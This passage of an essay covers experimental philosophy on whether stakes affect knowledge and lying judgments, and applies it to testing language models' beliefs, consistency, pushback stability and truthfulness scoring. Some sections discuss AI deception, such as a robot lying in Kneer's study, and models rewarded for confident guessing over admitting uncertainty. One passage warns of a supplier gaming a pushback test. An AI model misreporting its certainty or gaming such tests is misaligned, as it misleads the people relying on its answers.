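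*Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes* (2015) describes a first wave of studies, from 2010, that cast doubt on any such effect, and a second wave, from 2012, that supposedly vindicated it. Shurakov recounts in *The Stakes Effect* (2025) that when Francis and colleagues repeated one of the second-wave experiments in 2019, they found no effect with the pairs of stories that had produced one before, but did find one with a pair that hadn't. They concluded that effects of this kind are "hard to find and, if found, are small". In a large cross-cultural study, also from 2019, Rose and colleagues mostly found no effect, which they took to support classic invariantism.

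Some of the positive results may also have nothing to do with stakes. In DeRose's stories, the husband says "I know" when little is at stake and "I don't know" when a lot is. Turri found that people tend to agree with whatever a character says about his own knowledge, even when the stakes are the same. Readers who agree with the husband for this reason will seem to confirm contextualism.

Philosophers may have found the effect obvious because they read both stories side by side. In related experiments, Mark Phelan found that stakes influenced people's judgments when each person read both versions but not when each read only one. Nat Hansen suggests that this is because a single story gives readers no scale for judging how high the stakes are. His explanation would work well if the stakes were subtle, but many of the high-stakes stories involve somebody's death, which readers can recognize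 as serious without a second story.

On balance, the studies that hold the evidence fixed favour classic invariantism. Stakes may have some effect, but one this small and unreliable is a weak basis for a theory of what "know" means.

### Asking how much checking it takes

In Ángel Pinillos's *evidence-seeking* design, a student called Peter has written a two-page paper and has a dictionary for checking it. In one version, the paper is a rough draft and a few typos won't matter. In the other, if there is a single typo, he will lose his A, then his scholarship, and then his place at college. Pinillos asked people how many times Peter would have to proofread the paper before he knew that it had no typos, rather than whether he knew.

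People ask for more proofreading when more is at stake, and this result has held up well. Francis and colleagues found the effect, and *The role of confidence in knowledge ascriptions* reports it again, both for questions about when someone knows and about when someone doesn't.

People may have been answering a question about how carefully Peter *should* proofread, which would weaken the support this seems to give to both contextualism and pragmatic encroachment. Anyone can agree that he should proofread more carefully when his scholarship depends on it. Buckwalter found that stakes had much the same effect when the question was about what Peter believes, guesses or hopes, which suggests that people weren't paying much attention to the word "knows". Pinillos and Simpson replied with an experiment that asked the same people about "knows" and "hopes" together. Participants required between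 three and four rounds of proofreading for knowing but fewer than two for hoping, and the stakes still affected their answers about knowing.

That answers the objection about the word, but people may still decide when Peter knows by considering when he could responsibly stop. In another of Pinillos and Simpson's stories, Jessie has to check an airline's passenger list. On average, people said that he should check it 1.75 more times to be in the right, and that he would have to check it 1.87 more times before an ordinary person would say that he knows. Pinillos and Simpson think the two figures are close because people accept a principle linking knowledge to action, much like the one Hawthorne and Stanley defend. The figures also fit an invariantist explanation, which is that people answered the question about what Jessie should do both times.

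Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison of the two designs in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*. They asked both kinds of question in 17 populations across 11 countries and 14 languages, including indigenous groups that nobody had tested before. Across cultures, they found no evidence of a stakes effect when they asked whether a character knew, but did find one when they asked how much evidence the character needed. Differences between participants therefore probably don't explain why the earlier studies conflicted.

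Porter and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about when it is appropriate to say that someone knows something differ from when they actually say it. A classic invariantist can accept this and treat the practice as the better guide, just as a linguist pays more attention to how people speak than to the rules they think they follow. But one could also trust the beliefs instead, since people who have thought about how much checking is enough may have noticed something they overlook when they read a story quickly.

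### Asking people to stand by what they said

Dinges and Zakkou (2021), in *Much at stake in knowledge*, tried a third method, in which people decide whether to take back a claim to know something. They asked each participant to imagine driving home on a Friday with a colleague, Peter, who asks whether the participant knows if the bank will be open on Saturday. The participant remembers being at the bank on a Saturday three weeks ago and answers, "I know the bank will be open tomorrow."

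Then the participant's partner phones. In the neutral version, a child is sick and the partner asks the participant to make dinner and water the plants. In the high-stakes version, a very important bill is due, there is too little money in the account, and it would be a disaster to find the bank closed. In the counter-evidence version, the partner has seen a sign saying that another branch no longer opens on Saturdays, and this branch seems to have a similar sign. Peter then asks whether the participant stands by the claim to know, and the participant chooses "I do" or "I don't".

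Dinges and Zakkou also used a story about a student proofreading a paper. Shurakov repeated the bank experiment and added two variations. The table gives the share of people who did not stand by the claim.

| Experiment | Neutral | High stakes | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinges and Zakkou, bank | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| Dinges and Zakkou, typos | 5.9% | 24% | 58% |
| Shurakov, bank, same design | 7% | 53% | 95% |
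| Shurakov, bank, claim about Peter's knowledge | 11% | 61% | 94% |
| Shurakov, bank, only people who had chosen "I know" | 6% | 43% | 95% |

These effects are much larger than those in the evidence-fixed studies, and Shurakov's repetition, with 100 people for each version of the story, closely matches the original. The high-stakes phone call gives no information about the bank's hours, so it is hard to argue that people backed down because they had learned something. They also didn't back down just because somebody asked, since Peter asks the same question in the neutral version.

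The study in the last row addresses a weakness in the original design, which had people say "I know" without giving them a choice. Some may never have thought that a visit three weeks ago was good enough. Shurakov therefore let people choose between "I know" and "I don't know" at the start, and 53 of 450 chose "I don't know". Among those who chose "I know", the stakes still made a big difference.

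The row about Peter's knowledge matters most for choosing between theories. In that version, Peter is the one who remembers visiting the bank, and the participant says that Peter knows. The phone call raises the participant's stakes but not Peter's. If only the subject's stakes counted, as Hawthorne and Stanley hold, people should have kept saying that Peter knows, but 61% did not. Contextualism predicts this result because the attributor's situation has changed. So does Grimm's account, which counts the attributor's stakes too.

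Hawthorne replies that people "overproject" their own lack of knowledge, so a participant who no longer feels sure about the bank assumes that Peter doesn't know either. DeRose answers that participants might still deny that Peter knows even if they had far better evidence than he does, for instance because their partner works at the bank. Those participants would have no ignorance of their own to project. This version of the experiment would be easy to run, and its result would be more useful than another repetition of the original.

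Shurakov accepts that the retraction results can't distinguish contextualism from relativism, the view that the truth of a knowledge claim depends on the situation of the person *assessing* it. A contextualist would say that the participant's first "I know" was true by the standard that applied when they said it and remains true, while a relativist would say that it is false when the participant judges it by the stricter standard after the phone call. Participants were never asked whether their first statement was true.

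### Did they withdraw a claim or an assurance?

Shurakov thinks the retraction results seriously challenge classic invariantism. They do challenge anyone who says that stakes don't affect how people talk. But classic invariantists such as Rysiew already hold that people use "I know" to convey that nobody needs to check. A participant who answers "I don't" may only be withdrawing that assurance, because someone about to risk a financial disaster would be relying on the answer. Shurakov himself notes that people can decline to stand by a claim without taking it back.

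Many participants still stood by the claim. In the bank experiments, between 39% and 57% said that they or Peter knew, even though an error would be a disaster. In the typo experiment, 76% did. A contextualist can say that the standard rose less for these people, but then needs a way to tell which standard each person was using without relying on their answers.

Another explanation, which Shurakov credits to Dinges, is *asymmetric loss*. To judge whether someone knows something, we have to estimate how probable that thing is given their evidence, and we tend to shift an estimate in the safer direction when mistakes in the other direction would do more harm. People can then become more pessimistic about whether someone meets the standard for knowing, even if the standard stays the same.

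Harris and colleagues found this sort of shading in an experiment about a training site for military pilots. People looked at a map, part white and part blue, and estimated the chance that falling debris would land in the white part. They gave higher estimates when the white part represented a crowded town than when it represented wasteland, although the map was the same. The difference disappeared when they learned that the air force would have to use the site regardless of their estimates. Their estimates could then no longer lead to a bad decision, so they had no reason to err on the safe side.

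This is hard to tell from a change in the standard for knowing. Suppose, for example, that 40 of every 100 student papers contain a typo, and that each round of proofreading fixes half of those that still have one. The number with a typo falls to 20, then 10, then 5. If Peter counts as knowing that his paper has no typos once the chance of one is no more than 5%, he has to proofread three times. If high stakes raise the standard from 95% to 99%, he needs six rounds, because after five the chance of a typo is still 1.25%.

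Suppose instead that the standard stays at 95%, but people who hear about the scholarship assume Peter is a worse proofreader who fixes only a third of the remaining papers with typos each round. The number with a typo falls from 40 to about 27, 18, 12, 8, 5.3 and then 3.5, so he again needs six rounds. An experimenter who sees the answer rise from three to six can't tell whether people raised the standard or thought less of Peter's proofreading without also asking them how likely it is that a typo remains.

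*Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?* (2021) offers an explanation for why only some studies find the effect. It proposes that people respond less to stakes when a situation is psychologically distant from them, and that stories about fictional characters are too distant to show an effect that is common in real life. This fits the retraction experiments, which ask people to imagine that the disaster will happen to them. It fits the evidence-seeking results less well, because Peter and his scholarship are as fictional as the husband at the bank, so the wording of the question must matter too.

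The evidence suggests that when somebody has a lot to lose, people are more reluctant to vouch for a claim with the word "know" and want more checking first. It is much less clear that they use a stricter standard for knowing itself, because when experimenters ask participants most directly whether somebody knows something, the stakes usually have no effect on the answers.

### Do higher stakes make a statement more of a lie?

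Some philosophers hold that a person lies only when she knows that what she says is false. If they are right, and if knowing depends on stakes, then whether she lied should depend on stakes too. Shurakov and Wiegmann ran three experiments to test whether ordinary judgments about lying follow this pattern, which Shurakov summarises in *Experimental Contribution to Contemporary Ordinary Language Philosophy* (2025).

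In one of the stories, George is cooking for Frida, whom he doesn't much like. He gets his flatmate Hans to sneak peanuts into the meal. When Frida asks whether George has put peanuts in it, he says, "I didn't put any peanuts in the meal." This is literally true but very misleading. In the low-stakes version, Frida dislikes the taste of peanuts, and in the high-stakes version, she has a deadly allergy. People first rated how bad George's behaviour was and then said whether he had lied.

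The first experiment found no effect of stakes on whether people called the statement a lie. But people's moral ratings didn't differ much between the versions either, so in the second experiment Shurakov and Wiegmann used a sharper contrast, comparing situations in which lying is forbidden with situations in which it is obligatory, such as when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding. This time they found a significant difference, but it was no longer significant in the third experiment, a more carefully controlled version of the second. They conclude that any effect of stakes on what people call a lie is probably small.

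This supports a stable definition of lying, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge than it may seem. George arranged for the peanuts to go into the meal, so he would meet almost any standard for knowing they are there, even if the allergy raised that standard considerably. A better test would use a speaker whose evidence is only just good enough, such as someone who is fairly sure that a cake contains nuts but says that it doesn't. Theories that make knowledge depend on stakes would then predict a difference between the two guests. The experiments also used only literally true statements, and people already disagree about whether those can be lies.

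### What people say about robots

People seem willing to use the same words for machines. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 333. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist described as either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says, "The manager is currently not in the hotel."

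When the manager was in her office, 92% of people said Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. In another version, she had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true. Then 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. People also blamed the robot about as much as the human. The one clear difference was that people were less willing to say the robot had intended to deceive the guest when the statement was accidentally true.

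The story describes what Ken thinks, which is most of what is hard to establish about a real chatbot, and even uses the word "knows" for his grasp of the manager's routine. The experiment therefore shows that people will say a machine lied once they accept that it said something it believed to be false. It doesn't show how they would decide whether a chatbot that recommends a dangerous combination of drugs believed the drugs were safe.

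Kneer also reports that he and Michael Stuart earlier found that people ascribe knowledge to AI systems in moral situations about as readily as they do to humans or organisations. When people could say instead that the system had "knowledge" only in scare quotes, most declined, so they apparently meant the word literally. But Kneer also cites Banks, who found that people reason about a robot's behaviour much as they do about a person's, but are unwilling to say outright that it has a mind. Philosophers seem more reluctant still in the survey by Fierro and colleagues, though that survey was about real systems and knowledge in general, whereas Stuart and Kneer asked about imaginary systems in particular situations.

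None of these robot experiments varied how much anyone stood to lose. The obvious next step is to repeat the retraction design with a chatbot in Peter's place. Participants would first say that the chatbot knows two drugs are safe together, and then learn that a relative is about to take both. If they retracted the claim more often than they do for a human pharmacist with the same record of accuracy, that would suggest they hold machines to a higher standard.

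Researchers have also asked a language model to do the judging. Shurakov and three colleagues gave GPT-4 ten stories, in six languages, about statements that were literally true but misleading, and compared its answers with those of people who had read the same stories. Their answers correlated strongly, but GPT-4 called the statements lies 71% of the time, compared with 57% for people. It called them false less often than people did (42% against 49%). GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may differ. But anyone using one model to count another's lies should first compare its verdicts with people's, because a strict grader could make an honest model look worse than it is.

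### What usage can settle

The people who test language models could define "knows" in whatever way is useful to them, just as physicists can ignore what most people mean by "time", but they publish their results for readers who already use the word. The retraction experiments suggest that these readers would disagree about what a supplier is promising when it says that its model "knows" which drugs are safe to take together. If a patient's life were at stake, some would still accept the statement and others would want to withdraw it, even if they all agreed on the model's accuracy. Experiments can reveal such misunderstandings and show whether a proposed definition would prevent them.

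A hospital can't use surveys to decide how accurate the model has to be. If 97% accuracy is too low to keep its patients safe, it would still be too low if everyone in 17 populations agreed that such a model knows the answers. And if asymmetric loss explains the stakes effect, some of people's judgments about who knows what are mistaken, which is a good reason not to copy them into a standard.

Ordinary usage should count for more when the word is "lie", because calling something a lie is a public accusation and people will blame the model or its developer accordingly. In the study that Shurakov and his colleagues used for comparison, people counted misleading but true statements as lies more often than not. A developer may have good reasons to count only literally false statements, but if it announces on that basis that its model never lied in testing, it should say so next to the result.

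## What would a higher bar consist of for a language model?

A hospital that wants a model with a firmer grasp of drug interactions has to tell the supplier what to measure. Accuracy alone is an incomplete measure, because a model can be right 97% of the time and still change its answer when someone rewords the question or objects to the reply. It is also unclear whether any such test measures what the model believes. Knowing a claim normally involves believing it, and lying normally involves believing that what one says is false, so a model without beliefs could do neither in the usual sense.

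### Do models have beliefs or credences?

Researchers often report how confident a model is in some claim, and Keeling and Street defend three claims about these reports. Their claim about meaning is that researchers intend the reports literally. Someone who says that a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* can't just be giving the probability of the next word, because the report is about confidence in a claim about a film. Researchers are also doing more than extracting a useful number. Many of them want to train honest models, and they warn that a model could give figures that match its accuracy by imitating a person whose figures do. They would have no reason to give this warning if they didn't think a model could have its own degree of confidence.

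Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have credences at all. Researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true. But Keeling and Street point out that this would also work if the model had desires and happened to have stronger ones about true sentences. Even if the internal state is a kind of belief, it may not come in degrees, as credences do.

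Their doubts about measurement apply to each of the usual methods. If you ask a model how confident it is, you get one of many replies it might have given. If you count how often it repeats an answer, the count depends partly on settings you chose. If you look up the probability it gives to the word "Yes", you have to decide what to do about "sure" and "probably", and nobody has a good rule for combining a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into a single credence.

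A hospital can use a figure that reliably predicts which answers are wrong, whether or not that figure is the model's credence. The question is harder to set aside for a philosopher, or for someone who wants to accuse the model of lying.

Philosophers disagree about ascribing beliefs to models as much as about ascribing credences to them. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe several positions in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Sceptics think ascribing beliefs to models is a category error, while fictionalists think it is a useful pretence. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein accept that models have internal states that represent the world but doubt that these states are beliefs, partly because a model's answers vary so much with the prompt. David Chalmers suggests looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", which would resemble beliefs without sharing every feature of human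 ones.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are the least hesitant to attribute beliefs to models. They argue that people can reliably tell when someone has answered a question, that models plainly answer questions, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. This seems too quick. A recorded message can answer the question of when a shop opens, and nobody infers that the recording has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever could fairly reply that a recording can't handle a follow-up question, but then the case for beliefs depends on how well a model's answers fit together, which people can test.

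### Strict and lax requirements

Millière and Buckner summarise four requirements that Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose for counting an internal state as belief-like. The requirements have no fixed thresholds, so the table gives a possible lax and strict version of each, for a model's beliefs about which drugs are safe to take together.

| Requirement | Lax version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
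| Accuracy: the state tracks the truth | It separates true claims about drug pairs from false ones better than chance | It does so at least 99% of the time, including for rarely prescribed drugs |
| Coherence: the model's states are consistent with each other | The model does not treat a claim and its negation as both true | It also accepts everything that follows from the claim |
| Uniformity: one method of reading the state works across subjects | The method works for drug pairs that the researchers didn't use in developing it | It also works for geography, for negated sentences and in other languages |
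| Use: the model's outputs depend on the state | Changing the state changes the answer to a yes-or-no question | It also changes the model's advice on doses and alternatives, wherever the claim matters |

Requiring very high accuracy makes sense for knowledge but not for belief. If a state had to be accurate every time to count as a belief, a model could never believe a falsehood, and so could never make an honest mistake.

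Strict coherence is also too much to ask, as the platypus example showed. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) estimated how probable 12 open models took various claims to be, alone and in pairs, and checked the estimates against the rules of a version of probability theory. At most 0.21% of the pairs obeyed the rules exactly for any combination of model and subject. But the typical pair needed adjusting by only about 1.5 percentage points per probability for claims about cities, and 5 to 6 points for claims about medicines and word meanings. So a strict requirement would rule out nearly every belief these models might have, but most would meet a requirement with a tolerance of ten points.

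Uniformity differs from the other requirements because an apparent failure may come from the testing method rather than the model. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The models might still have had beliefs about the negations, in a form that the probes couldn't detect.

This suggests a rough way to tell whether a measure concerns the model's position or only our proof of it. If we could improve the result without changing the model or how people use it, the measure concerns our proof. For example, a better method of reading internal states can improve uniformity, and a longer test can estimate accuracy more precisely. But making the answers more accurate requires changing the model or how people use it.

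### Asking again and asking differently

The simplest check on an answer is to repeat the question. The same model could answer that two drugs are safe together 97 times out of 100 in one test and 60 times in another, although the first result seems to show a more settled view.

The reason is a setting called temperature. A model gives each candidate word *k* a score *x<sub>k</sub>*, and the temperature *T* controls how the scores become probabilities:

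*p<sub>k</sub>* = e<sup>*x<sub>k</sub>*/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> e<sup>*x<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup>.

Suppose that the only possible answers are "safe" and "unsafe", and that at a temperature of 1 the model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. Changing the temperature to *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "safe" is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. With the same weights, it is 97% at 0.25 and 60% at 2.

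Another common setting restricts the model to its most likely words and can remove "unsafe" from the options. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 without this restriction is the least distorting choice for studying credences, though they say we still have no reason to think the answer frequencies would then match the credences. A hospital should test the model with the settings its staff will use. If those settings make the model repeat the same answer, the consistency is real, but if that answer is "safe" and the drugs are dangerous together, the model will be wrong every time.

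Rewording the question is more informative, because an answer that depends on the wording is a poor basis for action. The tester then has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose she tries five wordings 20 times each, and the model is always right with four but right only ten times with the fifth. Its average is 90% and its worst result is 50%. The average is a fair guide if nurses use all five wordings equally often, but if everyone on one ward uses the fifth, half of the answers there will be wrong. Agreement across wordings can also be evidence of belief, and MASK, a benchmark for detecting lies, checks for consistent answers before crediting a model with a belief.

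Some inconsistencies appear only over a longer period. In 2026, for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, both over time and across different wordings. Full Fact found that many answers were reliable but a handful were clearly inconsistent, including one case in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer at all.

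A daily test can reveal problems that a hundred repetitions in one afternoon would miss, because the developer may have updated the model overnight or the chatbot may have found different web pages. For the same reason, a change in the answer doesn't show that a fixed set of weights is unreliable. Sometimes the answer should change. Full Fact also found chatbots presenting old information as current, and a chatbot that gave the same out-of-date figure for all ten weeks would be consistent but wrong.

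### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a much stricter rule. It has 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family are close variations on one task, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times in total.

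The top five of the 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, and they solved every family when Kelly and colleagues counted one success in several attempts as enough. Under the strict rule, these five passed an average of 85.8% of the families. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 passed 18.6%.

These figures also show that Astra's errors are concentrated in a small share of the families. Faisal gives Astra's accuracy on a single attempt as 97.8%. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers right in a row with a probability of 0.978<sup>16</sup>, and so would pass about 70% of the families. It passed 92.4%. Sixteen answers contain 16 × 0.022, or about 0.35, errors on average. Since all of these errors are in the 7.6% of families that Astra fails, a failed family contains about 0.35/0.076, or 4.6, errors on average.

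Clustered errors are easier to manage than scattered ones if users can find out where they are. Here, 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts that include an image. A user who knew this, and not just the overall accuracy of 97.8%, could check what the model says about images and rely more on what it says about text.

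Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five older models had got wrong in four attempts. This left out the questions that all five found easy, so the scores shouldn't be taken as estimates of how reliable models are on easy questions in general. The rule would be harsh on people. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so few of them would probably get 16 right in a row, but nobody would conclude that they can't count mugs. The rule makes more sense for an automated system that nobody checks, where one mistake can spoil everything that follows. By the rough test above, the exam mostly concerns the models' position, since more attempts would make the scores more precise but not higher on average.

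### Does a belief survive other beliefs and objections?

A model may be equally confident about two claims but give up one much more easily. Dies and colleagues describe a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile.

They base their measure on a proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, for whom a belief has to stay probable enough on the supposition of any claim that the person doesn't disbelieve. Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, and a single exception is enough to fail it. Dies and colleagues use the share of claims that leave the belief standing:

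*γ*(*P*) = (number of claims *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of claims *x*).

Here *P* is the belief, *x* runs over all the other claims in the same subject that the model doesn't disbelieve, and *t* is the threshold for belief.

To find these quantities, they feed statements to the model and use a probe to sort them into true, false and neither, which they treat as belief, disbelief and suspended judgment. They set *t* at the lowest probability of "true" among the statements sorted as true. Then they pair each belief *P* with each of the other claims *x* and apply a probe to the sentence "Given *x*, *P*". If a belief stays above *t* for 880 out of 1,000 other claims, its stability is 0.88.

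That was in fact the typical average for beliefs about which country a city is in. The average was 0.71 for beliefs about what medicines treat and 0.74 for word definitions. A belief's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in stability, so stability adds information. Different models also tended to have trouble with the same beliefs.

Dies and colleagues then tested whether the less stable beliefs changed more easily in conversation. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true or false, and challenged its answer three times, as a user who disagreed might. They averaged how far the probability of the original answer moved, up or down, after each challenge. If it went from 90% to 70%, then to 80%, then to 60%, the average would be about 17 percentage points.

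The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was typically only about one to three points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The measure counts movement in either direction, so a model that grows more confident when challenged will appear as unstable as one that backs down. These results are some evidence that the stability score reflects how a model behaves, but they are too weak to predict whether a model will keep a given answer when a doctor disputes it. The models were released between February 2024 and March 2025 and are well behind the current ones.

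Stability is meant to describe the model's position, but the score of 0.71 for medicines depends partly on how the researchers measured it. When Dies and colleagues estimated the conditional probabilities another way, the scores moved close to 1, although the ranking of the beliefs stayed similar.

A hospital would also need a stricter version. The threshold *t* marks where the model starts to believe something, and with three categories it can be as low as one third. A belief could therefore count as perfectly stable without coming near the 99% the hospital needs. The score also gives every other claim equal weight. A model might still believe that two drugs are safe together after supposing each of a thousand facts about unrelated medicines, but stop believing it after supposing that the patient is elderly, and the belief's score would still be 0.999. The hospital should care much more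 about the one exception, because many of its patients are elderly.

More stability isn't always better, as Dies and colleagues say. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score even if it were wrong. A good test of pushback would therefore include both empty objections, such as "Are you sure?", and real evidence, such as a new trial that found an interaction. The model should keep its answer in the first case and revise it in the second. A supplier that tested only with empty objections could pass by training the model to keep its answer regardless of evidence.

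### Right answers that never come out

All the measures based on answers can miss information that a model has but doesn't show in its answers. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, measures how often a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, partly to detect such information.

A lax standard would credit a model with some knowledge of a fact if it ranked the right answer above the wrong one in more than half of the pairs, since guessing would get about half of them right. A strict standard would require it to rank the right answer higher in every pair, because a single wrong answer ranked above the right one is enough to produce a mistake.

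In some cases, a model met the strict standard internally but never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. Anyone relying on repeated questioning would reasonably have concluded that the model didn't know the answer. The thousand failures put the chance of the model giving a right answer below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but they don't show what information it has.

Whether to test only a model's answers or also look for internal signs of knowledge depends on the decision. A hospital that reads the model's answers gains nothing from information that never appears in them, so it should test the answers. A developer who wants to know whether a model has dangerous knowledge should look for internal signs as well. The model's repeated failure to answer is weak evidence of safety, because someone might later find a prompt that brings the information out.

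### How many right answers in a row?

Suppose the hospital measures accuracy and will accept an error rate of up to 1%. It tests the model on questions drawn at random from the ones its staff will ask, and the model makes no mistakes. How many questions does the hospital need to ask?

If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the hospital needs a run so long that a model with an error rate of 1% would achieve it less than 5% of the time:

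0.99<sup>*n*</sup> < 0.05, which gives *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, a model needs 299 right answers in a row. For an error rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives close approximations (300 and 3,000), because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. By the same rule, a chatbot that answered one of Full Fact's daily questions correctly on all 70 days could still be wrong on about 4% of days.

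| Error rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Going down a column raises the accuracy that the hospital requires of the model, while going across a row raises only how confident the hospital must be that the model meets that requirement. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes about 2.3 times as many questions, but lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many, as well as a model good enough to pass the longer test.

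The highest acceptable error rate links the table to the cost threshold. It is one minus that threshold, or *G*/(*G* + *L*), and dividing 3 by it gives the number of questions needed, roughly 3(1 + *L*/*G*). The curious reader, whose *L*/*G* is 9, needs about 30 right answers in a row, and the hospital, with a ratio of 99, needs about 300. At a ratio of 999, the hospital would need about 3,000.

Requiring a perfect run, however, will often reject a model that is good enough. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the rate the hospital allows, would answer 299 questions without a mistake only 22% of the time. A single error would leave the hospital without proof that the model meets its standard, but wouldn't show that the model falls short. The hospital could instead plan a longer test that allows some errors. If it allows one, it needs 473 questions for the same 95% confidence. On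 3,000 questions, the model would make about 15 mistakes, and the hospital could then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.8%. The hospital has to set the length of the test in advance, though, because a supplier that can keep adding questions until the result looks good will often get a good result by luck.

### Three thousand answers to one question

The arithmetic assumes that each question is drawn independently from the ones staff will ask. Asking a single question 3,000 times doesn't meet this assumption, even if the model gets it right every time. At a temperature near zero, the model will give practically the same answer every time, so the last 2,999 answers add almost no information. At a higher temperature, the repetitions show that the model rarely gets this question wrong when it is worded this way, but they don't show how it does on questions about other drugs.

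Asking a model the same question many times can't show that its answer is true. If the model learned about two drugs from a faulty review, it may repeat the review's mistake 3,000 times, however the question is worded, and defend it against every objection. Somebody has to compare the answer with a source that doesn't share the mistake.

The mistake is harder to notice when a tester mixes the two kinds of sampling. Suppose that a model is always wrong on 2% of the questions that staff ask and always right on the rest. If she asks it 100 different questions 30 times each, there is about a 13% chance (0.98<sup>100</sup>) that none of them are ones it gets wrong, and she will get 3,000 right answers. According to the table, this would put the error rate below 0.1%, when it is actually 2%. If she had asked 3,000 different questions once each, the model would have made about 60 mistakes.

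## Should a truthfulness test ask a model to be surer when errors cost more?

A truthfulness test measures how well a model avoids false statements. A model can do well by answering more questions correctly, or by abstaining (for example, saying "I don't know") when it would probably be wrong. Models often don't abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. None of them abstained. ChatGPT gave a statistical term, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a shopping scheme. PGGB is actually the Production Guild of Great Britain.

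### Why guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so a model maximizes its expected score by guessing however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten tests from popular leaderboards gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods, so they can unintentionally select for guessing.

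Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if a right answer earned one point, an abstention earned none, and a wrong answer lost just a tenth of a point, GPT-5-mini would average 0.139 points per question and o4-mini 0.129. GPT-5-mini was also no worse at finding the answers. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

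### Stating the price of a mistake

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and telling the model the penalty in the prompt. The tester picks a threshold *t*, at least 0 and below 1. The model gains 1 point for a right answer, gets nothing for abstaining and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer.

In the drug example, the cost threshold was *L*/(*G* + *L*). Here *G* is 1 and *L* is *t*/(1 − *t*), so *G* + *L* is 1/(1 − *t*) and the threshold is *t* itself. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering therefore pays only when

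*p* > *t*.

The table shows how fast the penalty grows, and what a model that is 80% likely to be right can expect from answering.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.99 (the hospital) | 99 | −19 |

An equivalent form of the rule gives 1 for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the first form. The second form is easier to explain in a prompt. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

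Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, connects the rule with C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition. If only two answers are possible, Chow's analysis implies that abstaining never beats answering when *t* is 0.5 or less, because the likelier answer always has a probability of at least one half. A penalty of 1 therefore gives a model no reason to abstain on a yes-or-no question, such as whether two drugs are safe together, so a test made of such questions needs a bigger penalty.

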